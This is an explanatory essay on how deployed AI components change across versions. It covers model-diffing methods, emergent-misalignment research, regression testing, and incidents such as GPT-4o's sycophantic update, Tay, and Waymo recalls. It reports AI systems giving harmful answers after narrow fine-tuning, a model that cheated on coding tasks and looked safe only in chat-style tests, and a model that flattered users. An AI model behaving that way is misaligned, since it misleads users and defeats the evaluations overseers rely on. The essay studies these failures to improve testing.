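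In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) applied this to Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights, and Google's chat-tuned version of it. The original form of crosscoder marked 3,176 features as new, but most of them also existed in the old model. Training this crosscoder penalises long directions, which can shrink a weak direction to nothing. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in the new model and 0.1 in the old. Its score is ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95, which already counts as new, and the penalty may shrink the old direction to 0, raising the score to 1.

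Another form of crosscoder keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and largely avoids this error. The new features it identified include some that respond to false statements by the user and several connected with refusing requests. But adding all the dictionary's features to the old model's activations closed only 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole responses. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that the model now uses on different occasions. This limitation would be serious for the hospital, which needs to know whether the alarm has started using an old feature for ordered blood tests in new cases.

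A version swap is harder to study because the two networks may have different layouts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the method to such pairs, but notes that standard training favours shared features, since each feature is meant to help rebuild both models. The method can therefore make two models look more alike than they are. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a standard model with one that uses only some of its parts for each input. It finds no clear division into old, new and shared features. Some features classed as shared have opposite directions in the two models, which makes it doubtful that they have the same meaning in both.

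### Inside emergently misaligned models

Emergent misalignment is a good test for these methods. It occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair. They built a dictionary of 2.1 million features and measured how active each was before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activity increased most, they selected the ten with the strongest effect on harmful answers.

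One of these features represents what the researchers call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models give fewer. The original model therefore already had a feature that could produce the bad behaviour, and fine-tuning made it more active. A search for missing or added parts could have overlooked this change. In another experiment, training on about 200 harmless examples reversed the misalignment, which fits the earlier finding that old abilities return quickly.

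*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests whether such a pattern exists before the bad training begins. Nadaf ran identical responses through an unaltered model with 14 billion weights, describing the speaker once as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the unaltered model made up to 45.4% of answers harmful. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so harmful answers may have fallen to zero partly because the training no longer worked. The experiments also cover only one model.

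Fine-tuning on different kinds of bad examples may act through some of the same parts of a model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a model with three billion weights separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads by how much each moved the original model's activations towards those typical of harmful answers. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model. Harmful answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports version. When they replaced random heads from the same layers instead, the rates were 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%.

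This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the harm, although the final test used only nine prompts. They aren't the whole cause, since the medical version still gave harmful answers more than a fifth of the time. All three versions also came from the same starting model, which makes shared heads more likely.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own pattern of misalignment reduced its harmful answers, but removing the pattern found in another version, trained on insecure code, increased them. So a hospital that has studied one fine-tuned version of a network can't assume the same repair will work on the next.

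The number of changed features is also a poor measure of how much has changed for users. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sorted the features whose activity had risen or fallen most in several misaligned models. Most seemed to concern things like particular words or the structure of a conversation. Among the rest, features for manipulation and sarcasm had grown stronger, while those for refusals and crisis response had weakened. Only someone who knows what the model is for can decide which of these differences matter.

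A misaligned model has nearly all the same parts as the original, so someone could call it the old mechanism in a bad state rather than a different mechanism. On either description, the model no longer responds to the same reasons, and earlier tests of how it responds to reasons no longer apply.

### Different circuits, same answers

Conversely, researchers might find different circuits in the January and September networks even though both alarms page for the same patients in every test. The difference may come from the method. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that several circuits can each be a valid explanation of what one small network does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found the same in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, where changing the sample of inputs led researchers to different circuits that did the same job. If one unchanged network can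 yield several circuits, finding a new circuit after retraining doesn't show that the network now works differently.

Researchers also cannot assume that different circuits are always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different reasonable choices of analysis led to circuits that did not do the same job. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared two ways of disabling the same neurons: setting their outputs to zero and replacing their outputs with those from another input. The two methods gave completely different results on whether the neurons mattered.

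Dictionaries of features are unstable too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, built dictionaries of 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B. When they changed only the random seed, keeping the model and data the same, just 30% of the features were shared between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, later found that this instability is less of a problem than it seems, because the features that recur carry most of the useful information and the others often come from a stable subspace that each run divides up differently.

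A hospital that built one dictionary in January and another in October might therefore find a match of only 30% even if the network had not changed. It should first repeat the analysis several times on the January network. A difference between January and October would be evidence of a change only if it were clearly larger than the differences between those repeats.

The alarm can still track the right reasons after a real change of circuit. If the new network estimates the breathing trend by another route but would page for the same patients, it is as responsive to those reasons as before. But the hospital loses a reason to expect the old and new networks to agree about patients outside the tests, so it has to test the new one on more patients.

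Studies of the alarm's internals can help the hospital choose which patient cases to check first. If researchers found that the feature for an ordered blood test had become much more influential since January, staff could start with patients who were deteriorating before any doctor had ordered the test.

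## Behavioural tests of one version against the next

Few hospitals can study the inside of a vendor's neural network, but any hospital that still has the old version of an alarm can run it and the new version on the same patients. Comparing the two versions' decisions shows which reasons each one acts on, which is its responsiveness profile. Developers usually summarise such comparisons as an average, which leaves out most of the profile.

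### The same miss rate, different patients

Suppose staff collect the records of 1,000 patients who deteriorated. The old and new alarms each miss 50 of them, but only 20 patients are missed by both.

| | New alarm pages | New alarm misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old alarm pages | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old alarm misses | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The miss rate stays at 5%, but the new alarm misses 30 patients whom the old one caught and catches 30 whom the old one missed. The average hides this because it depends only on the difference between gains and losses:

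change in accuracy = share newly caught − share newly missed = 3% − 3% = 0

The result would also be zero if no decision had changed, or if the two alarms had missed entirely different patients.

The 30 newly missed patients are regressions, also called negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides them by all the cases tested, which gives 3%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the 950 cases that the old version got right, which gives 3.2%. *RADE* (2026) counts changed outcomes in both directions, which gives 6%. The hospital in the earlier example limited this last measure to 0.5% per update. Staff can use it to find cases to inspect, but it misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. If the new alarm paged for the same patients as the old one but displayed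 the wrong bed numbers, the measure would be zero.

None of these figures shows whether the 30 patients have something in common, such as a painkiller overdose. If they do, the alarm may no longer recognise a whole type of reason.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed.

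Some of those changes may be noise, because language models generate text partly at random. Chen and colleagues estimated the noise on an opinion survey by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two March runs differed on 2.8% of answers, the two June runs on 7.0%, and the March and June versions on 27%. Chance therefore accounts for only a small part of the change in survey answers.

A test on prime numbers made the study famous. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. The critics tried 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30. They found that the March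 version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost an ability.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it was right about half the time. These composites were easier than the ones the critics used, since more than half of a random sample would be even. The critics are probably right that neither version could handle the hard numbers, but the March version distinguished many easy composites from primes, and the June version didn't.

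The drop in accuracy seems to have come from a change in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. The prompt asked it to think step by step, and its average response fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. The June version may still have been able to do the arithmetic, but it no longer worked through the steps when asked.

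The critics' distinction between habit and ability matters for repairs, since a new prompt may be enough to make the model use an ability it still has. It matters less for guidance control, which depends on the process that operated. If the usual prompt no longer makes the model do the arithmetic, its ability to do so does not contribute to the answer. The critics note that users can suffer much the same effects whether the model has lost an ability or only changed its habits.

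The study also shows why the test should include the surrounding software. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% because the June version added formatting marks around the code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, up from 52% with the earlier version. A system that ran the model's output directly would therefore have become much worse even though the model had become better at programming.

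### Regressions behind a higher average

Sheng and Lu compared old and new versions of several open models, most with 7 to 9 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Every new version was more accurate on average. But on one set of programming problems, the old versions in the five main comparisons had each solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. Some regressions were on easy questions, such as which animal is the loudest on Earth. One old model correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

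*MUSCLE* (2024) found regression rates of more than 60% for some updates and tasks, with more regressions where the overall gain was smaller. A small change in the average score therefore does not indicate that the new version behaves like the old one.

These counts can be misleading if researchers ask each question only once. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked 2,000 questions ten times each and borrowed a test that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. For each question it calculates

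RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S

where p is the share of correct answers and S is the standard error of the difference. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the question counts as reliably changed.

Average accuracy rose from 37.0% for Llama 3 to 38.6% for Llama 3.1. By this test, the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in economics, law and psychology but did worse in physics. Qwen 3 improved on Qwen 2.5 in physics but did worse in law.

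These figures are probably too high, because Cacioli used a single S of 0.085 for every question in the Llama comparison. With that value, a change of two correct answers out of ten counts as reliable. But if a model gets a question right half the time, the standard error is about 0.22, and a difference of two answers could easily be luck. Cacioli also checked the totals by shuffling the version labels, and concluded that Llama's losses exceeded chance but Qwen's did not.

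The repeated runs still show that a single run is unreliable. In the Llama comparison, asking each question once with the randomness turned off missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 questions it flagged had not reliably changed. The hospital's alarm has no randomness, so running each version once is enough. If the component contained a language model, the staff would need to run each version several times on each patient.

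Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that could identify regressions as they happen. On multiple-choice questions, the best sign was the new model's low confidence in its answer. Given one regression and one answer that had stayed correct, this sign ranked the regression as riskier 82% to 85% of the time on the main test. Without already knowing that the old answer was right, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. For programs, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the new program was often more useful, but no sign worked best in every case.

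They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one comparison this caught 29.4% of the regressions and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In others it brought no clear gain, because the old model got some of those requests wrong that the new one would have got right. The hospital could instead run both alarms and page a nurse when either one goes off. It would then miss only the 20 patients whom neither alarm catches, though nurses would have to answer both alarms' false pages.

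### Training on one subject, changes in another

An update can make a network worse at tasks unrelated to the new training, for instance through catastrophic forgetting. Researchers measure forgetting by testing the network on its old tasks before and after it learns a new one.

Repeating every old test takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for an easier way to predict forgetting. One candidate is KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's. Sheng and Lu report that, in 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found it a strong and consistent predictor of overall forgetting, while Howard Chen and colleagues found it limited and inconsistent. In Sheng and Lu's own tests, related measures helped predict individual regressions on some tasks and updates but not on others. A small shift in a network's outputs is therefore a poor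 reason to skip the old tests.

Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 (cited in Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). In Kaplan's own test, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-9B refused fell from 87.1% to 78.6% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, but the test included only 35 requests, so the drop could be due to chance.

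Training on harmful data can affect a model's behaviour beyond the training task. Jan Betley and colleagues, who named this effect emergent misalignment, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for instance asserting that AI should enslave humanity. The training had little effect when they presented the same code as educational. The rate of harmful answers varies a lot between models. In nine open models that Dickson trained on insecure code, it rose from 0.07% to only 0.68%, but it doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format. An evaluation that used only ordinary questions would have underestimated the problem.

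Kaplan tested how much bad data it takes to change a model's behaviour in other areas. He fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then asked each copy 30 questions, each worded six ways, to see whether it would turn down more resources, access or influence than its task needed. Another model classified the replies. Every copy answered the full set twice so that Kaplan could measure how much the results varied between runs of the same copy.

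When all the medical answers in the fine-tuning data were harmful, 84.5% of the model's replies were acceptable, compared with 96.6% when all of them were correct. The model also complied with 38% of harmful requests, up from 13% before any fine-tuning. In a preliminary experiment covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score stayed the same and, like the hospital's miss rate, hid clear changes in some of the seven.

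### Unchanged weights, different behaviour

Those results came from a model that reasoned before it answered. Kaplan then switched the reasoning off and retested the same copies. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable replies, compared with the copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
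| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the model seemed almost unaffected as long as it reasoned first. The same weights showed a 30-point drop when the model answered without reasoning. Kaplan concludes that the harmful training had changed the model's disposition, and that reasoning kept the change from showing in its answers.

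Each result is correct for the process tested. If the component reasons before every answer, investigators should hold that setting fixed, and the good result is then evidence in its favour. But operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, and a certificate based on the first test provides no evidence about the component after that change. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. The experiment covers two small models, only one of which can reason, so the effect may be larger or smaller in others.

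A provider can also keep a model's weights the same but change when it reasons. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared June and August results for a model with a fixed version name. One part of the bias had halved, while a related part hadn't changed. In June the model had reasoned in 59% of runs. In later runs to recover its reasoning, the model reasoned every time, so the researchers could no longer test the June system.

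The program around a model can matter as much as its settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. With the lower-scoring program, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other program kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The 99.9% score came from a lower reasoning-effort setting, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the scores were 62.7% and 98.6% when both programs used the maximum setting.

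OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's later results support its point that the program around a model affects the score.

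ARC Prize reports both scores because the one from the standard program allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows what a model can do with its own company's tools. For certification, the relevant score is the one for the program the hospital will use. If the hospital later changes that program, it should repeat the test, even though the model's weights are identical.

Outsiders may not know whether the weights, the settings or the surrounding program have changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 in October through the same interface that another group had used in August, just after its launch. The balance between its good and bad behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A difference in method between the two groups could explain the reversal, but ChatGPT-4o changed little in the same comparison, which makes that less likely.

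Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect silent updates. They send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. The numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so they repeat the request on each date and calculate

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

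To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the researchers shuffle the two sets of responses together many times and recalculate S each time. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers then monitored 189 live services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of them.

The hospital can use this method to decide when to repeat its tests, but not to judge whether the new version is better or worse. A fixed test input also reveals only changes that affect the score for that input. If the staff had sent the alarm the same complete patient record every hour, the score would have stayed the same in May, because the vendor changed only how the software treats a missing breathing rate.

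### People who know the old version's mistakes

A new version can be more accurate than the old one and still lead its users to miss more. Suppose the old alarm misses 50 of 1,000 deteriorating patients, and 40 of the 50 have kidney disease. The nurses have noticed this, so they check kidney patients themselves and find all 40, which leaves ten patients missed. The new alarm misses only 30, but none of them has kidney disease. If the nurses go on checking the kidney patients and trusting the alarm about everyone else, all 30 go unnoticed, three times as many as before.

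*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) reports experiments in which people worked with an AI adviser whose mistakes followed a learnable pattern, such as being wrong about blue squares. A compatible update might leave it wrong only about small blue squares, so anyone who had learned to distrust its advice on blue squares could carry on as before. An incompatible update introduced new kinds of mistakes. Compatible updates improved the team's results, while incompatible ones made them worse even though the adviser itself had become more accurate. The team's performance later stabilised again.

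Nurses would probably take longer to adjust because they rarely encounter a patient the alarm has missed. Each missed patient may come to harm before the nurses notice the new pattern. The hospital should therefore measure how many patients both the nurses and the alarm miss.

Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new mistakes during training. *MUSCLE* does this by training a small add-on, which reduces regressions by up to 40%, according to Cacioli. But the more closely a new version has to match the old one, the more accuracy it may lose. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) improved this trade-off by fitting updates to individual users. The improvement was about 20% on average and up to 300% for some users. Fitting updates to individuals would be harder with a ward alarm, because the nurses share one version and may have learned different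 things about it. Telling them which patients the new alarm misses would be simpler, but the hospital can do that only if it has examined the regressions one by one.

### Patients outside the test

A test that finds no regressions can still miss some. Suppose the staff run the new alarm on 300 randomly chosen patients whom the old alarm caught, and it catches all of them. Let p be the share of all such patients that the new alarm would miss. The chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So the staff can be reasonably confident that the new alarm misses no more than about 1% of these patients. If the hospital has 5,000 of them a year, the new alarm could still miss about 50 a year.

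Kaplan's experiment had similar limits. The smallest change it could detect 80% of the time was about 3 points with reasoning on, but about 8 points in a typical comparison with reasoning off. The 4.7-point drop in the table could therefore be noise. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

A random sample may also contain no examples of a rare condition. If one patient in 1,000 has it, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including nobody with it. The hospital can add such patients on purpose, provided someone thinks of the condition.

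Adding more patients of the same kind to a test doesn't show how an update handles conditions the test leaves out. If every record has a complete set of readings, even a million perfect results don't show what the update does when a patient's breathing sensor slips off. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases, to find regressions, and on a fresh set that differs from the usual cases. The person who wrote the update is often the best person to suggest what the fresh set should contain.

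The staff also cannot safely infer how a fine-tuned model will respond to an untested reason from its responses to the tested ones. For example, few people would have guessed that fine-tuning a model on insecure code would change its answers to questions about enslaving humanity.

A model may also behave well only on questions that look like tests. Kaplan describes an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. After further safety training on chat-style questions, it looked safe in chat tests but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent. Kaplan found no sign of this problem in his own results, though he couldn't rule it out. A hospital that certifies such a model as an agent should therefore test it on the work it will do on the wards, and record which kinds of patient and task each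 test covered.

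## Deployed systems that changed after release

Companies test new versions of their AI systems before release, but harmful changes still reach users. Several companies have published dated accounts of such cases. These accounts are good evidence that deployed components change in most of the ways the hospital's alarm did, and they often show who was in a position to know. They can't show how common harmful changes are, because companies rarely write about updates that went well or whose faults nobody noticed.

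### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to changes in training, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had added to the others it used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and some other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

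Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give them 3 and 9. If clicks count for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.3. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.0. Both signals score the answers as before, but training now pushes the model's weights toward the flattering answer.

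The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its release process had no test for it. The company released the new version anyway, a decision it now calls wrong. It didn't announce the change to users because it expected the effect to be subtle.

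After two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on 29 April that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025). Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with different instructions, and the old weights again. To tell which version produced an answer from that Tuesday, investigators would need to know the hour and whether the user had a subscription.

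The rollback also shows why comparing weights is useful. Once OpenAI restored the old weights, its earlier tests of them applied again, provided the surrounding software was also the same. The company didn't have to work out how much the flattering version differed from the old one.

OpenAI's account shows that people inside the company had a reason to hesitate, but not that anyone was to blame. Blame depends partly on how often testers had voiced similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, which OpenAI doesn't report. If they had doubts about nearly every update, overruling them was more reasonable than it looks now.

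### Tay's day on Twitter

Users' clicks affected GPT-4o only after OpenAI had used them in a round of training. Users had a quicker influence on Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Twitter users provoked Tay into racist and sexist posts, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours.

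How the criteria for sameness apply to Tay depends on how it stored what users taught it. The conversations may have altered its weights, or they may have only added to a stock of phrases, changing its memory but not its weights. In both cases its design stayed the same all day. With the same design and kinder users, Tay might have been harmless, but this does not help in judging the posts it actually sent, for the same reason that applied to the alarm with the rising threshold.

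Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did, can fix a fault introduced by an update, but not a fault in how a component learns. If Microsoft had restored the original Tay, the chatbot would have been exposed to the same users and could have failed again in the same way. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent, which meant changing the design or the conditions of use.

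### Faults in the software that runs the model

A deployed model's answers can get worse without any retraining. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about the quality of the answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that serve the models.

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
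- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to text that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- A change to the code for choosing words triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

The compiler fault went back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a precision problem in the serving software. The software used 16-bit numbers for some steps in picking the next token and 32-bit numbers for others, so the steps could give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. In August the engineers rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which now sometimes gave completely wrong results.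 The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Comparing weights would have revealed nothing here, as with the hospital's May update. Unlike with the alarm, people who used the same model on the same day could get answers from different mechanisms. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages tended to go there too. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of messages misrouted never rose above 0.18%. A judgement about "Sonnet 4 in August" is therefore too broad, and investigators would need a record of which server produced the answer.

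For several weeks Anthropic didn't know about the faults either. Staff saw the complaints but couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual variation. Their tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. They reversed the faulty changes between 2 and 12 September, though the routing fix took a few days longer to reach every service. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its public status site that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). The comparison with secret manipulation fits this case badly because nobody intended the effect, but users were no better able to take precautions than if they had been secretly manipulated.

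In 2026 Anthropic investigated another wave of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium to shorten the wait for answers. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, so the model continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, along with a tighter limit on the text between steps. Broader testing later showed a 3% drop in performance on one test. The company had undone all three changes by 20 April. The changes did not affect developers who used the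 same models through Anthropic's programming interface.

Anthropic told users about the lower reasoning setting in a message inside the product, and users could change it back. Most kept the new default, and many then complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Even with notice, these users couldn't judge how the change would affect their work until they had tried it.

According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo, an outsider to Anthropic, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that Claude Code had shifted from studying code before changing it towards changing it straight away. Anthropic hasn't confirmed everything in her analysis, but the symptoms match. Anthropic's own staff were slower to notice the problem, partly because many of them used a different build from the public one and so weren't testing the mechanism their customers had.

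### Cars that receive updates remotely

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, released new software on 20 August 2025 and deployed it widely in mid-September. Waymo's account to the US road safety regulator is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). With the new software, cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. But the August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car.

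An engineer who compared the software part by part might have approved the older feature because it had not changed, but the harm came from a combination, as it did with GPT-4o's rewards. The software also failed to act on a reason it had recognised. The cars slowed or stopped, so it had evidently detected something to stop for, but it then gave priority to getting out of the way. A test of whether it could recognise school buses in photographs would have found nothing wrong.

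Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of a car illegally passing a school bus on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It knows of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, 18 days after the last car received the fix, and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

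The school district in Austin had less confidence in the repairs. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the district counted 19 illegal passes since the school year began, five of them after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. The fix took almost two weeks to reach every car, so any of those five may have involved a car still running the old software, and the district could not have told from the roadside which version a car had.

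A later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and its software asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The US National Transportation Safety Board reports these preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

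Presumably the car would have waited if the assistant had said "Yes". The January mechanism therefore includes the assistant, and a certificate that covered only the software would have missed the part that failed. Anyone who only counts illegal passes would group this incident with those in the autumn and conclude that the fix had not worked. The facts so far do not establish that the assistant was to blame, since that depends on what the video feed showed and how long the assistant had to answer.

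Tesla discovered a harmful update much faster. On Saturday 23 October 2021, it sent new software to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving system. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), when a car woke from a low-power mode, two of its chips could stop communicating with each other. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and produced false speeds for other vehicles, which could make the car brake suddenly for no reason. Customers reported the problem the next morning, and within hours Tesla was cancelling the update, restoring older software or switching off automatic emergency braking on the affected cars. On Monday it began installing a corrected version. In all, 39 customers reported the problem, and Tesla knew of no crashes.

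How soon a company discovers a bad update depends partly on whether the people affected can recognise the fault. A driver will notice sudden braking, but Waymo's cars had no driver, and a passenger might not know the law on school buses. Tesla's emergency measures also changed its cars. A driver whose car lost automatic braking on Sunday was safe from false alarms but had less protection in a real emergency.

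A component can also be dangerous without having changed. In June 2026 Waymo decided on another recall because its cars had driven into construction zones on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the affected production dates run from March 2022 to May 2026, and Waymo does not attribute the fault to any one release. Comparing each version with the last can't reveal a fault they all share. The remedy did change the mechanism. Waymo changed the software and also gave its remote assistants more ability to help a car that enters such a zone.

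### Replacement models and shared names

Vendors also replace models openly. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex, its programming agent, after 31 August for people who signed in with a ChatGPT account. It named GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement and reminded users to update their saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Customers who paid for access through OpenAI's API could keep using GPT-5.4.

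A month's notice gives users time to run both models on their own work and look for regressions. The announcement can't list those regressions because OpenAI doesn't know what each customer has built. Scheduled tasks are the most likely to be overlooked because they run unattended. Some users may not notice that the model has changed. *Codex Models*, a page of OpenAI's documentation, explains that users who haven't chosen a model get the one OpenAI recommends. When the recommendation changes, their component changes too, even though they have edited nothing.

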